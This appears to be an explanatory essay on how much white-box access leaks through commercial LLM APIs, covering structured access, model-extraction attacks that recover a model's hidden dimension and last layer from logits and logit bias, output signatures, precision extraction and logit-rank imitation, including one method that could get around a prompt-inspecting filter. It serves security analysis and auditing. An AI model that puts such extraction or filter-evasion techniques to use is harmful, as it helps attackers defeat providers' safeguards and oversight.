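# How much white-box leverage leaks through black-box AI model APIs

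## What an API withholds and why that is thought to protect

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request something from another. Companies that build large AI models commonly sell access to them this way. A customer's software sends text over the internet, the model runs on machines the company controls, and an answer comes back. The customer never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers (parameters) that determine how it turns input into output. Offering a model only through an API is called API-only deployment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this with their most capable models. The alternative is to publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, retrain it or examine its internals.

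Withholding a model's weights protects an expensive asset from competitors. Many developers and policy researchers also regard it as a safety measure, because some of the things a person might do to a model seem to require access to its weights. White-box leverage is whatever a person can achieve by reading or changing a model's internals, and leakage is the part of that leverage that an API user obtains without the weights. The more leverage leaks, the less a developer can rely on the API as a safeguard.

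### One request, from prompt to answer

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a tutorial by a Google engineer, contains a request short enough to trace in full. The customer asks Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models, to label the restaurant comment "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." as Positive, Negative or Neutral.

The provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of network, a layer multiplies the incoming numbers $a$ by a matrix of weights $A$, adds further weights $b$, and applies a fixed non-linear function $g$, giving $g(Aa + b)$. Language models have more elaborate layers that work on the same principle. The weights are the same for every customer and request, while the intermediate values, called activations,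 differ each time. Researchers care about activations because they contain what the model has worked out on the way to its answer, in a form that people can partly decode.

At the top of the stack sits one last internal vector. The number of values in it is the model's hidden dimension. A final matrix of weights converts this vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, and a log-probability is the natural logarithm of the result:

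$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In Dong's example the API returns log-probabilities of −0.0214 for Neutral, −4.8219 for Positive and −5.6293 for Negative, or roughly 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Dong correctly presents these numbers as a measure of the model's confidence, but they also show the differences between logits. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a term that is the same for every token, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two logits (here 4.8 between Neutral and Positive). A customer who sees log-probabilities therefore sees the output of the model's last layer, except for a common constant.

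*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes how a provider turns logits into text. The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, then applies the softmax to get probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens. The software then discards all but the top candidates, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws a token at random from them. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

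Answering a customer's query doesn't require computing gradients. Developers use gradients in training, where their software compares the model's output with the desired output and works backwards through the layers to find how fast the error changes as each weight changes. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradients can also be computed with respect to the prompt, to find which alterations would make a chosen output more likely.

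Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. The model generates the trace token by token, like the rest of its output, but providers have come to treat it as part of the model's internals.

### Access levels, and why an API has no single one

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as activations or token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any process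 on the model indirectly. They say the only white-box technique it rules out is copying the model's parameters.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the same split to define three levels of evaluator access. The levels are meant to spell out the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently. Its grey-box investigator is typically a business that deploys another company's model and has its own logs, prompts and records of tool calls, but cannot see the model's internals. Casper and colleagues' definitions are more useful for questions about weights.

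Commercial APIs do not fit well on a single scale from weaker to stronger access, because each is a bundle of features that the provider adds and removes separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) comes close to using such a scale, on the reasoning that stronger access brings an auditor nearer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Hosted fine-tuning is hard to place on it. The customer uploads training data, and the provider runs the training on weights the customer never sees. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning above grey-box access, yet OpenAI sold it for years to customers who had a good deal of control over the model but could not inspect a single activation.

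Providers have been exposing less through their APIs. Liu and colleagues found that probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens were available for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, five through Microsoft's Azure service, and none for GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. The Gemini finding is already out of date. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked in August 2026 whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug, and was told on Google's forum that their absence is intended for all 3.x models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs developers to drop log-probabilities from any request in which the model reasons first. Customers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or, according to OpenAI's reasoning guide, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. They can on the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, so those models still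 seem to allow a little grey-box access.

OpenAI is also withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July it limited access to those that had recently run a tuned model. From 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs, although their existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

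Providers restrict access to reasoning traces in the most elaborate way. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens that customers cannot read. A June 2026 version of its guide, *Reasoning models*, describes a summary available on request, but the sample summary reveals little. For a question about the capital of France, it mentions only that the model considered adding "just a hint" of Parisian charm and decided to keep the answer short. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar scheme for Claude. A different model writes the summary, recent models omit it by default, and no setting returns the raw text. The customer receives the full trace in an encrypted form that only Anthropic can read, and sends it back on later turns so that Anthropic's server can decrypt it and continue the reasoning.

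These changes make older evidence harder to apply. An experiment on an API that returned log-probabilities and sold fine-tuning may be weak evidence about an API that does neither, even if both are called black-box. Providers could also reverse the trend next year for commercial reasons.

### What people want internals for

Someone who holds a model's weights can do at least five things that an ordinary API customer cannot obviously do:

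- Retrain it. Businesses want a model that knows their documents and house style. A malicious user may want to train away its refusals. Auditors fine-tune too, to find out whether a dangerous ability lies dormant under the trained behaviour.
- Edit or steer it, by altering particular weights or by adding something to the activations mid-run that pushes behaviour in a chosen direction. This is mainly a research tool, but anyone who wants a model to stop refusing has a use for it.
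- Search for inputs by gradient. An attacker uses gradients to find prompts that get past the model's safeguards (its trained refusals, and the filters, monitoring and account controls around it). An auditor runs the same search in the hope of getting there earlier. Casper and colleagues judge such attacks more efficient than black-box ones and more reliable at turning up rare failures.
- Probe its representations, which means reading activations to learn what information the model has and how it uses it. Interpretability researchers want this, and so do auditors who would rather not take the model's account of itself on trust.
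- Run it unmonitored. A hospital may have good privacy reasons for wanting no outside company to see its queries. A person planning a crime wants the same thing.

A provider could in principle let outsiders retrain, steer, search and probe a model through an interface, and Charnock and colleagues point to structured APIs as a way to give evaluators some of these tools without handing over parameters. But a provider can't offer the last item, unmonitored use, to someone who distrusts the provider without giving them a copy of the model, at least with today's ordinary cloud services.

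The list also shows why auditors come up so often in arguments about access. They want nearly everything an attacker wants, so a barrier that stops attackers will also stop auditors unless someone gives the auditors separate access.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane's chapter *Structured Access* (2022) is the clearest early statement of the idea that an interface can serve as a safety measure. At the time, AI researchers who worried about misuse mostly argued over which results, code and models to publish, which Shevlane thought was the wrong way to frame the problem. A file of weights is information that people can copy and inspect, but on the right computer it is also a tool that people can use without seeing the file. He compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

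He argues that selective publication fails because knowledge of how to do something does not divide neatly into harmless and harmful parts. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. A user either could not run the model at all or found substitute code online and had full use of it. Publication also cannot be reversed, and the first recipients can pass the information on to people the developer would never have approved.

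Structured access means giving people controlled, revocable use of a system without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the model or be procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a language model giving diagnoses can vet its customers instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another like it. Without them, a user could retrain the model to remove its refusals.

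Cloud deployment suits both kinds. The provider can watch how customers use the model, close accounts, cap queries, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The user also "has no local copy of the software to modify". Shevlane's working example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered at the time to approved users through an API.

He was more careful than some who later appealed to the idea. He noted that users might train a new model on the old one's outputs, and suggested query quotas as a check. He wanted APIs to offer fine-tuning, with the developer vetting the changes, and interpretability tools for outside researchers, but he asked how much such tools could reveal before users could recreate the model. The tradeoff was therefore present from the start, since every feature that restores some of the benefits of open release also gives users a little more access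 to the model.

Shevlane also addressed the complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that giving everyone a copy frees each user but gives the public no say over how others use the technology. Whether or not that answers the complaint, leakage matters here because the public gets something in return for the concentration of power only if the controls on modification and reproduction hold.

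### The barrier argument

The barrier argument is the part of Shevlane's case that concerns internals. Shevlane does not present his case as a proof, and people who rely on it seldom do, but this part can be put into premises as follows.

- P1. Some interventions on a model need access to its internals.
- P2. The API withholds both sight and control of those internals.
- P3. What the API returns does not reveal them.
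- P4. No other route reaches the same ends.
- Conclusion: API-only deployment prevents those interventions.

The argument depends on the weights staying on the provider's servers. An attacker who steals a copy has full white-box access, and preventing that theft is the role of ordinary computer security.

Read very literally, P1 to P3 are enough for the conclusion. If retraining this model requires its weights, and the customer can neither access nor infer them, the customer cannot retrain it. P4 is needed because almost nobody wants to retrain a model for its own sake. Someone who wants a model without refusals wants the answers that the original refuses to give. If a clever prompt or a different model supplies them, withholding the weights hasn't kept those answers from the customer, even though it prevented retraining. P4 is the most demanding premise because it covers every model and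 method available anywhere, and a provider has no control over most of those.

P2 is true of a plain text interface. It becomes doubtful once the provider sells hosted fine-tuning, which gives customers some control over the weights without letting them see them. Whether P3 holds depends on how much numerical detail the API returns. Charnock and colleagues list as a known risk that log-probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension.

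The word "prevents" also makes the conclusion easy to refute. Even a route that costs millions of dollars, or recovers only one layer out of a hundred, would refute it. Such a route would not refute the weaker claim that the API makes these interventions slower and more expensive. That claim may be enough for a policymaker, but it needs different evidence, about prices and who can afford them.

### Three ways for leverage to leak

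White-box leverage can leak when someone uses an API to recover a model's parameters, change the model, or copy its behaviour into another model. These routes break different assumptions about why an API protects a model, and they call for different remedies.

Recovering parameters from a model's answers contradicts P3, and the provider cannot take back what is learned about the original model. Changing the model through hosted fine-tuning contradicts P2, but the altered model stays on the provider's machines, where the provider can test it, monitor its use and delete it, so most of Shevlane's use controls remain available. Copying the model's behaviour, usually by distillation (training a student model on a teacher model's outputs), contradicts P4. The copier gets full, unmonitored white-box access, but to a different model that may not share the properties that mattered in the original.

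Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or to build another model that behaves like it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of success, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the extracted model gives the right answer on a task, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included.

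Suppose two models each sort 100 restaurant reviews into good and bad, and each gets 90 right. They agree on all 100 if they get the same ten wrong, but disagree on 20 if they get ten different ones wrong. Their test scores are equal in both cases, and the scores don't measure how the models handle inputs outside the test.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how large the gap can get. They used a model to label a set of small pictures of clothing, then trained copies on those labels, varying only the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy was about 90%. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures doctored to fool the original, and 60.2% of images made of random noise. Fixing the random choices raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%, and tiny differences in the graphics chips'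 arithmetic accounted for the remaining disagreement. For these small image classifiers, agreement means choosing the same label. A chatbot can phrase the same answer in many ways, so there is no single obvious way to measure a copy's fidelity. Still, it would be surprising if copies of much larger models matched more closely on strange inputs merely because they matched on benchmarks.

Exact recovery, meaning the same architecture and the same value for every weight, is an even stricter standard, and for common kinds of network it is impossible from answers alone. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling all its incoming weights and halving all its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a layer. Because no number of queries can distinguish these variants, the most an outsider can hope for is a functionally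 equivalent model, one that gives the same output on every possible input.

That limit is less reassuring for providers than it might seem. A functionally equivalent model lets its owner retrain the weights and compute gradients, and an attack prepared on it will work on the original. Many attackers need far less than functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a capable model without paying to develop one, so he needs only accuracy and would rather not copy the original's mistakes. Someone doing reconnaissance wants to learn how the original fails, so he needs fidelity on the unusual inputs where trained copies agree least.

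## Recovering parameters from a model's answers

According to P3, what an API returns does not reveal the model's internals. For very simple models this was already false in 2016, when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, recovered models from commercial services by solving equations. Suppose a lender uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, to estimate the probability $p$ that an applicant will repay. The model multiplies the applicant's income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$ by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from zero to one. Anyone can undo the squeezing:

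$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

A customer who chooses the inputs and sees $p$ has three unknowns left, and three suitable queries determine them. A model with a thousand inputs requires 1,001 queries.

Neural network parameters are harder to recover because each layer applies a non-linear function, so the weights no longer appear in one simple equation. Researchers made progress on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on, and the crease's position depends on that neuron's weights.

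*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work on recovering a model's parameters. Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who can obtain the gradients of a two-layer ReLU network can copy it almost bit for bit. Jagielski and colleagues then observed that ordinary queries are enough, because an outsider can estimate a gradient by adjusting an input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Several groups extended the attacks to deeper but still tiny networks. Carlini and colleagues describe the typical target as a three-layer network with 100 neurons.

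They give five reasons why the earlier attacks don't carry over to a commercial language model. The model accepts only tokens, and no token lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so an outsider can't make very small changes to the input. Its neurons mostly use functions other than ReLU. It has components the attacks can't handle, such as attention, which moves information between tokens, and normalisation, which rescales activations. It is orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted before. And the API returns numbers with only a few digits, while the attacks need very precise outputs.

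### A bottleneck at the last layer

Earlier attacks started at the input and worked upwards. Carlini and colleagues started at the output, and so did Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, who made the same discovery independently. The step from the final hidden vector $x$ to the logits $z$ is unusually simple, because it is a single multiplication by a matrix of weights $W$:

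$$z = Wx$$

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, computes 32,000 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, from a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows what this means. Let the tokens be "yes", "no", "maybe" and "never", and let the last layer be

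$$\begin{pmatrix} z_{\text{yes}}\\ z_{\text{no}}\\ z_{\text{maybe}}\\ z_{\text{never}}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}$$

For every prompt, the logit for "maybe" is the sum of the logits for "yes" and "no", and the logit for "never" is twice "no" minus "yes". If one prompt produces the hidden vector (2, 1), the logits for "yes", "no", "maybe" and "never" are (2, 1, 3, 0). A second prompt with hidden vector (0, 3) gives (0, 3, 3, 6). A third with (1, −1) gives (1, −1, 0, −3), which is half the first answer minus half the second. Every later answer is also a weighted sum of the first two, so all the answers lie on a plane in four-dimensional space.

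An outsider who sees only the logits can find the hidden dimension by counting how many answers are independent of each other. If the hidden dimension is two, only two answers are independent, however many the outsider collects. For a real model the count comes to 4,096 or 8,192. Carlini and colleagues prove that the count can never exceed the hidden dimension, and that it equals the hidden dimension unless the weights or the hidden vectors fall into an even smaller space, which is very unlikely. Because of rounding, surplus answers are never exact mixtures of earlier ones, so the researchers measure how widely the answers spread in each independent direction. The spread drops sharply past the true dimension.

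The same answers reveal most of what there is to know about $W$. Written side by side, the first two answers of the toy model form a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\\3&3\\0&6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The outsider has the matrix on the left, which is the true last layer $W$ multiplied by a small square matrix $G$ made of the two hidden vectors. They don't know $G$ and can't learn it from more queries, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vector $G^{-1}x$ gives the same logits as the original. $G$ and its inverse cancel. Researchers therefore say the layer is recovered "up to a linear transformation", meaning that the outsider knows the plane exactly but not which axes the model uses to locate points on it.

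Log-probabilities are nearly as good as logits for this purpose. Finlayson and colleagues prove that a model's probabilities have the same low-dimensional structure.

### What the 2024 papers recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested their method on open models, where they could check the result. They recovered the hidden dimension to within one for GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of LLaMA. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of the documented 768, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

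To measure how well they had recovered the last layer, they found the matrix $G$ that best aligned their copy with the original and averaged the remaining errors. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer. The errors were several hundred times smaller than random for the LLaMA and Pythia copies, and 30 to 50 times smaller for the GPT-2 copies.

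With OpenAI's permission, they then tried five of its commercial models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

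OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and compared the recovered layers of ada and babbage with the real ones, finding errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the other three models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they did not disclose the size of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The often-quoted price of $2,000 for extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's last layer is the estimate for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

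Finlayson and colleagues, who had made no such promise, published an estimate. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the outputs varied almost entirely within 4,600 to 4,650 dimensions. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the count. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference.

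That guess is weaker than the rest of their paper because a model's hidden dimension is not always a power of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, and two of the four sizes of Meta's LLaMA have hidden dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656. They also use the guess to infer that gpt-3.5-turbo has roughly seven billion active parameters, as other models with that hidden dimension do. They add that the total could be much higher if the model uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the weights take part in each answer. The firm result is an upper limit of about 4,650 on the model's hidden dimension.

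Still, P3 was false for these APIs. Customers could learn a fact that OpenAI had chosen to keep secret, along with millions of weights, usually for less than the price of a laptop.

### How much of the model that is

The last layer of LLaMA 7B is a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix with about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. In LLaMA 65B it has twice as many weights, 262 million, but they make up only 0.4% of the model. The share falls because the last layer grows in proportion to the hidden dimension, while the matrices in earlier layers grow with its square, and larger models have more of them. A larger vocabulary raises the share. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, so its last layer has about a billion weights, or 1.5% of the model. Much of the later work in this area relies on Pythia 70M, a small research model whose last layer holds more than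 a third of its weights, so a success on that model can sound more significant than it would be on a commercial one.

Even these figures slightly overstate the leak, because the number of entries in the unknown matrix $G$ is the square of the hidden dimension. For LLaMA 7B that is 17 million numbers, which leaves about 114 million that an outsider could determine.

The last layer by itself provides almost none of the things people want internals for. Nobody can run it or usefully retrain it without the layers that feed it, and it gives no gradients with respect to the prompt. It comes closest to helping with probing. A complete set of logits carries the same information as the final hidden vector, so anyone who could obtain the full set had, in effect, the activations of a single layer in unfamiliar coordinates. Carlini and colleagues write that there "appear to be no immediate practical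 consequences" of learning the layer. They list some possible ones: a model's width is a clue to its total size, the stolen layer might strengthen other attacks, and changes in the layer might show how a provider's fine-tuning service works.

Finlayson and colleagues also point out that once someone knows the space in which a model's outputs lie, they need far fewer queries to get each further complete output, and they can share that knowledge with others. Easier access to complete outputs helps people train a student model on a teacher's probabilities or try to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities it produced. Both threats already existed, though, and the researchers thought their method's benefits to customers outweighed the harm to providers.

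The last layer matters much more when the rest of the model is public, because it may be the only secret part, even if it holds just 2% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered the private last layer of a model built on a published encoder.

### Why the method stops there

The researchers wrote in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that the attack could probably not be extended to the whole model. They explain that the method relies on a property of linear maps that a single non-linear step destroys.

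Suppose a model has one hidden number $x$ and two outputs. If the outputs are $x$ and $2x$, every answer lies on one line. The answers for $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are multiples of each other, so an observer can tell that a single number produced them. If the outputs are $x$ and $x^2$, the answers lie on a curve. They are now (1, 1) and (2, 4), which are not multiples of each other, so an observer who counts independent answers finds two, even though there is still only one hidden number.

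Every layer below the last has this problem. After removing the effect of $W$, an outsider sees only the final hidden vector, which has already passed through normalisation and many non-linear layers. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further. They did not prove that it can't be done, but researchers had recovered several layers only from small ReLU networks, which had precisely the properties that language models lack.

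It is also an open question whether the recovered layer can be determined exactly. Providers often store weights in compressed form, rounding each one to one of a few permitted values. Almost every choice of $G$ would produce some weights outside those values, so in principle the rounding might reveal the true matrix. The general version of this problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it, but particular cases may still be easy.

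### Signatures in the output

If each model's answers lie on a different plane, the plane identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Pythia 70M, whose developers published its weights from many points in training. An output from one of these checkpoints lay on that checkpoint's plane and not on any other's, even those of the checkpoints just before and after it. An auditor could identify a model this way without knowing the prompt.

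This kind of leakage could be useful to customers. If the logits change while the plane stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the plane changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. A customer could also discover that a company was selling someone else's open model under its own name, although the company could escape detection by fine-tuning the model slightly. Finlayson and colleagues hoped that providers would see this leakage as a feature.

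However, anyone who has recovered the plane can easily forge logits that lie on it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) examines a further restriction on the outputs, which Carlini and colleagues had described in an appendix. Almost all language models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, which gives it a fixed length. In the toy model, the hidden vectors would lie on a circle instead of anywhere on the plane, and the last layer would stretch that circle into an ellipse. In a real model, the ellipse has thousands of dimensions.

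The researchers generated outputs from four open models (Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss) and measured how far each output lay from each model's ellipse. Even after they moved every output onto the other models' planes, each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

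Finding an unknown ellipse takes far more data and computation than checking an output against a known one. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the hidden dimension, and if the API returns only a few values at a time, the total cost of collecting them grows with the cube. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the data would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipse to the data is a bigger obstacle. They did this for a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Extrapolating from their running times, they estimated that the computation for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warned readers not to take the exact figure seriously.

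The shape of the ellipse also contains information about $G$ that the plane does not, and Carlini and colleagues show that knowing it would roughly halve the number of unknowns. For large models, though, recovering the ellipse takes vastly more work than recovering the plane, and it reveals nothing about the layers beneath the last one.

### Rankings without probabilities

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a provider can't avoid the problem by leaving out the tokens' scores if its API still returns the full order of the tokens, from most to least likely.

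Over many prompts, some pairs of tokens tend to rise and fall in the rankings together. These correlations approximate the correlations between the tokens' logits, which reflect the last layer. The method assumes that the hidden vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that every token's logit varies by about the same amount from prompt to prompt. The researchers found that the assumption about logits held well and the Gaussian assumption held only roughly. They still recovered Pythia 70M's hidden dimension and an approximate copy of its last layer from the rankings, and the copy improved with more rankings.

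The copy was much cruder than those made from logits in 2024. The copied layer could produce hardly any of the original model's rankings, and the copy resembled the final model less than the model's previous checkpoint did. The demonstration also used a very small model and complete rankings of all 50,304 tokens, far more than a commercial API would normally return.

Truncating the list removes most of the danger. For Pythia 70M, the top 370 or so tokens were enough to distinguish the model from a close relative trained on similar data. An outsider needed about 16,000 to build a copy of the last layer that was closer to the original than that relative's. The researchers suggest that a provider could safely return as many ranked tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, which was 512 here and would be 4,096 for a typical model with seven or eight billion parameters. That would give customers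 a signature without giving them the weights. The signature would also be hard to fake, because constructing a different last layer with the same set of possible rankings is at least NP-hard. The researchers prove this only for the worst case and note that nobody knows how hard the average case is, so the signature falls short of a cryptographic guarantee.

### Numerical precision from twenty numbers

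The smallest leak is the number format a provider uses for its logits, which can usually be identified from a single request. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026) that 20 log-probabilities are usually enough. The common 32-bit format FP32 represents values near one in steps of about 0.0000001, while the 16-bit format BF16 takes half the memory but has steps of about 0.008.

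The test works because log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits. If a model stored its logits as multiples of 0.25, three of them might be 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. Their log-probabilities would be −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028, which aren't multiples of 0.25, but the gaps between them are still exactly 0.75. In a blog post on precision extraction, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the chance of 20 BF16 values all fitting the coarser grid of an 8-bit format by accident is about one in $10^{30}$.

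They first tested the idea on GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model whose logits they had rounded themselves. It worked, except that they mistook one 8-bit format for another in 11% of cases. They then tested commercial models with 100 prompts each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 appeared to use FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts gave the same result, but no provider has confirmed the results.

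A competitor would gain little from this, because it concerns only the logits and a model can use other formats elsewhere. Any further high-precision arithmetic on the logits would make a coarse format look like FP32, and adding a little random noise to the returned values would defeat the test. The finding could help a customer notice that a provider had switched to a cheaper way of running its model without saying so. It matters for P3 mainly because numbers published for an innocent purpose contained unintended information about how the model was run.

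### Patterns across longer answers

All of these results concern the probabilities for one next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether similar patterns hold across whole passages of text. They built large tables from open models. Each row was a prompt (a "history"), and each column paired a possible continuation (a "future") with one candidate for the token after it. Each entry was the logit the model gave that candidate after reading the history and the future.

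If such a table has low rank, every row is a mixture of a small number of basic rows, just as every answer in the toy model was a mixture of two. One could then predict everything the model might say after a new prompt by mixing what it would say after a few others. Golowich and colleagues found that the tables have approximately low rank for a wide range of open models. The approximation stayed about as good as they enlarged the tables to as many as 10,000 histories and futures. The bottleneck in the last layer cannot explain the pattern, because it restricts only one token at a time. The pattern is absent in an untrained model and appears early in training.

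In one experiment, Golowich and colleagues generated a continuation of a text as OLMo-1b, an open model with a billion parameters, might have written it, without ever showing the model the text. They queried the model only on nonsense prompts and combined its answers. The results were coherent and closer to the model's real behaviour than the output of an earlier training checkpoint. They point out that this method could get around a filter that inspects prompts, since the filter would never see the real one. The experiment used full access to logits, which no major provider offers.

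In a follow-up published six weeks later, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that an algorithm can learn to imitate a model with approximately low logit rank by querying its logits. The number of queries and steps grows only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a mathematical description that plausibly fits modern language models.

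The theorem makes two strong assumptions. First, the learner can submit any sequence of tokens and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. Ordinary samples of text would not be enough, because even models of logit rank two can encode problems that experts believe no efficient algorithm can solve from samples.

Second, the approximation has to improve quickly as the rank $d$ increases. The bound on the imitation's error grows with both the error of the low-rank approximation and the rank, so the increase in rank would outweigh a slow improvement in the approximation. The proof requires the approximation error to shrink like $1/d^{C}$ for some large constant $C$. When Golowich and colleagues measured it on the open model OLMo2-1b, it shrank like $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving the error means multiplying the rank by about a thousand. They acknowledge the gap between the required and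 measured exponents, which is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing definite about any existing model.

In practice, they ran only a simplified version of the algorithm, on an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and obtained a rank-4,000 imitation. One of the imitation's stories contained a nonsensical line in which an upset baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

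The theorem also gives the learner only a way to produce text whose overall distribution is close to the original model's, without any of that model's weights. Because the guarantee covers text the original is likely to produce, the learner's version can still disagree widely with it on strange inputs, where someone who needs fidelity most wants agreement. Even a much stronger version of the theorem would therefore threaten P4 more than P3.

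### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues noticed the weakness in the last layer in 2020, but only realised in October 2023 that it affected commercial APIs. They told the affected companies that December and waited the customary 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, shortly before the paper came out.

Google and OpenAI both restricted customers' ability to use log-probabilities and logit bias in the same request. Logit bias lets a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Developers use it to keep a model to a fixed list of answers or to block unwanted words. By combining the two features, the researchers had been able to learn the log-probabilities of all tokens, even from an API that returns them only for the top five. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models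 had not been vulnerable.

The restriction made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features made it ten times cheaper. By that estimate, the cost of recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would have risen from about $8,000 to $80,000. Finlayson and colleagues roughly estimated the cost for a similar model at $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. A rival company could afford any of these sums but would have no obvious reason to pay them for one layer.

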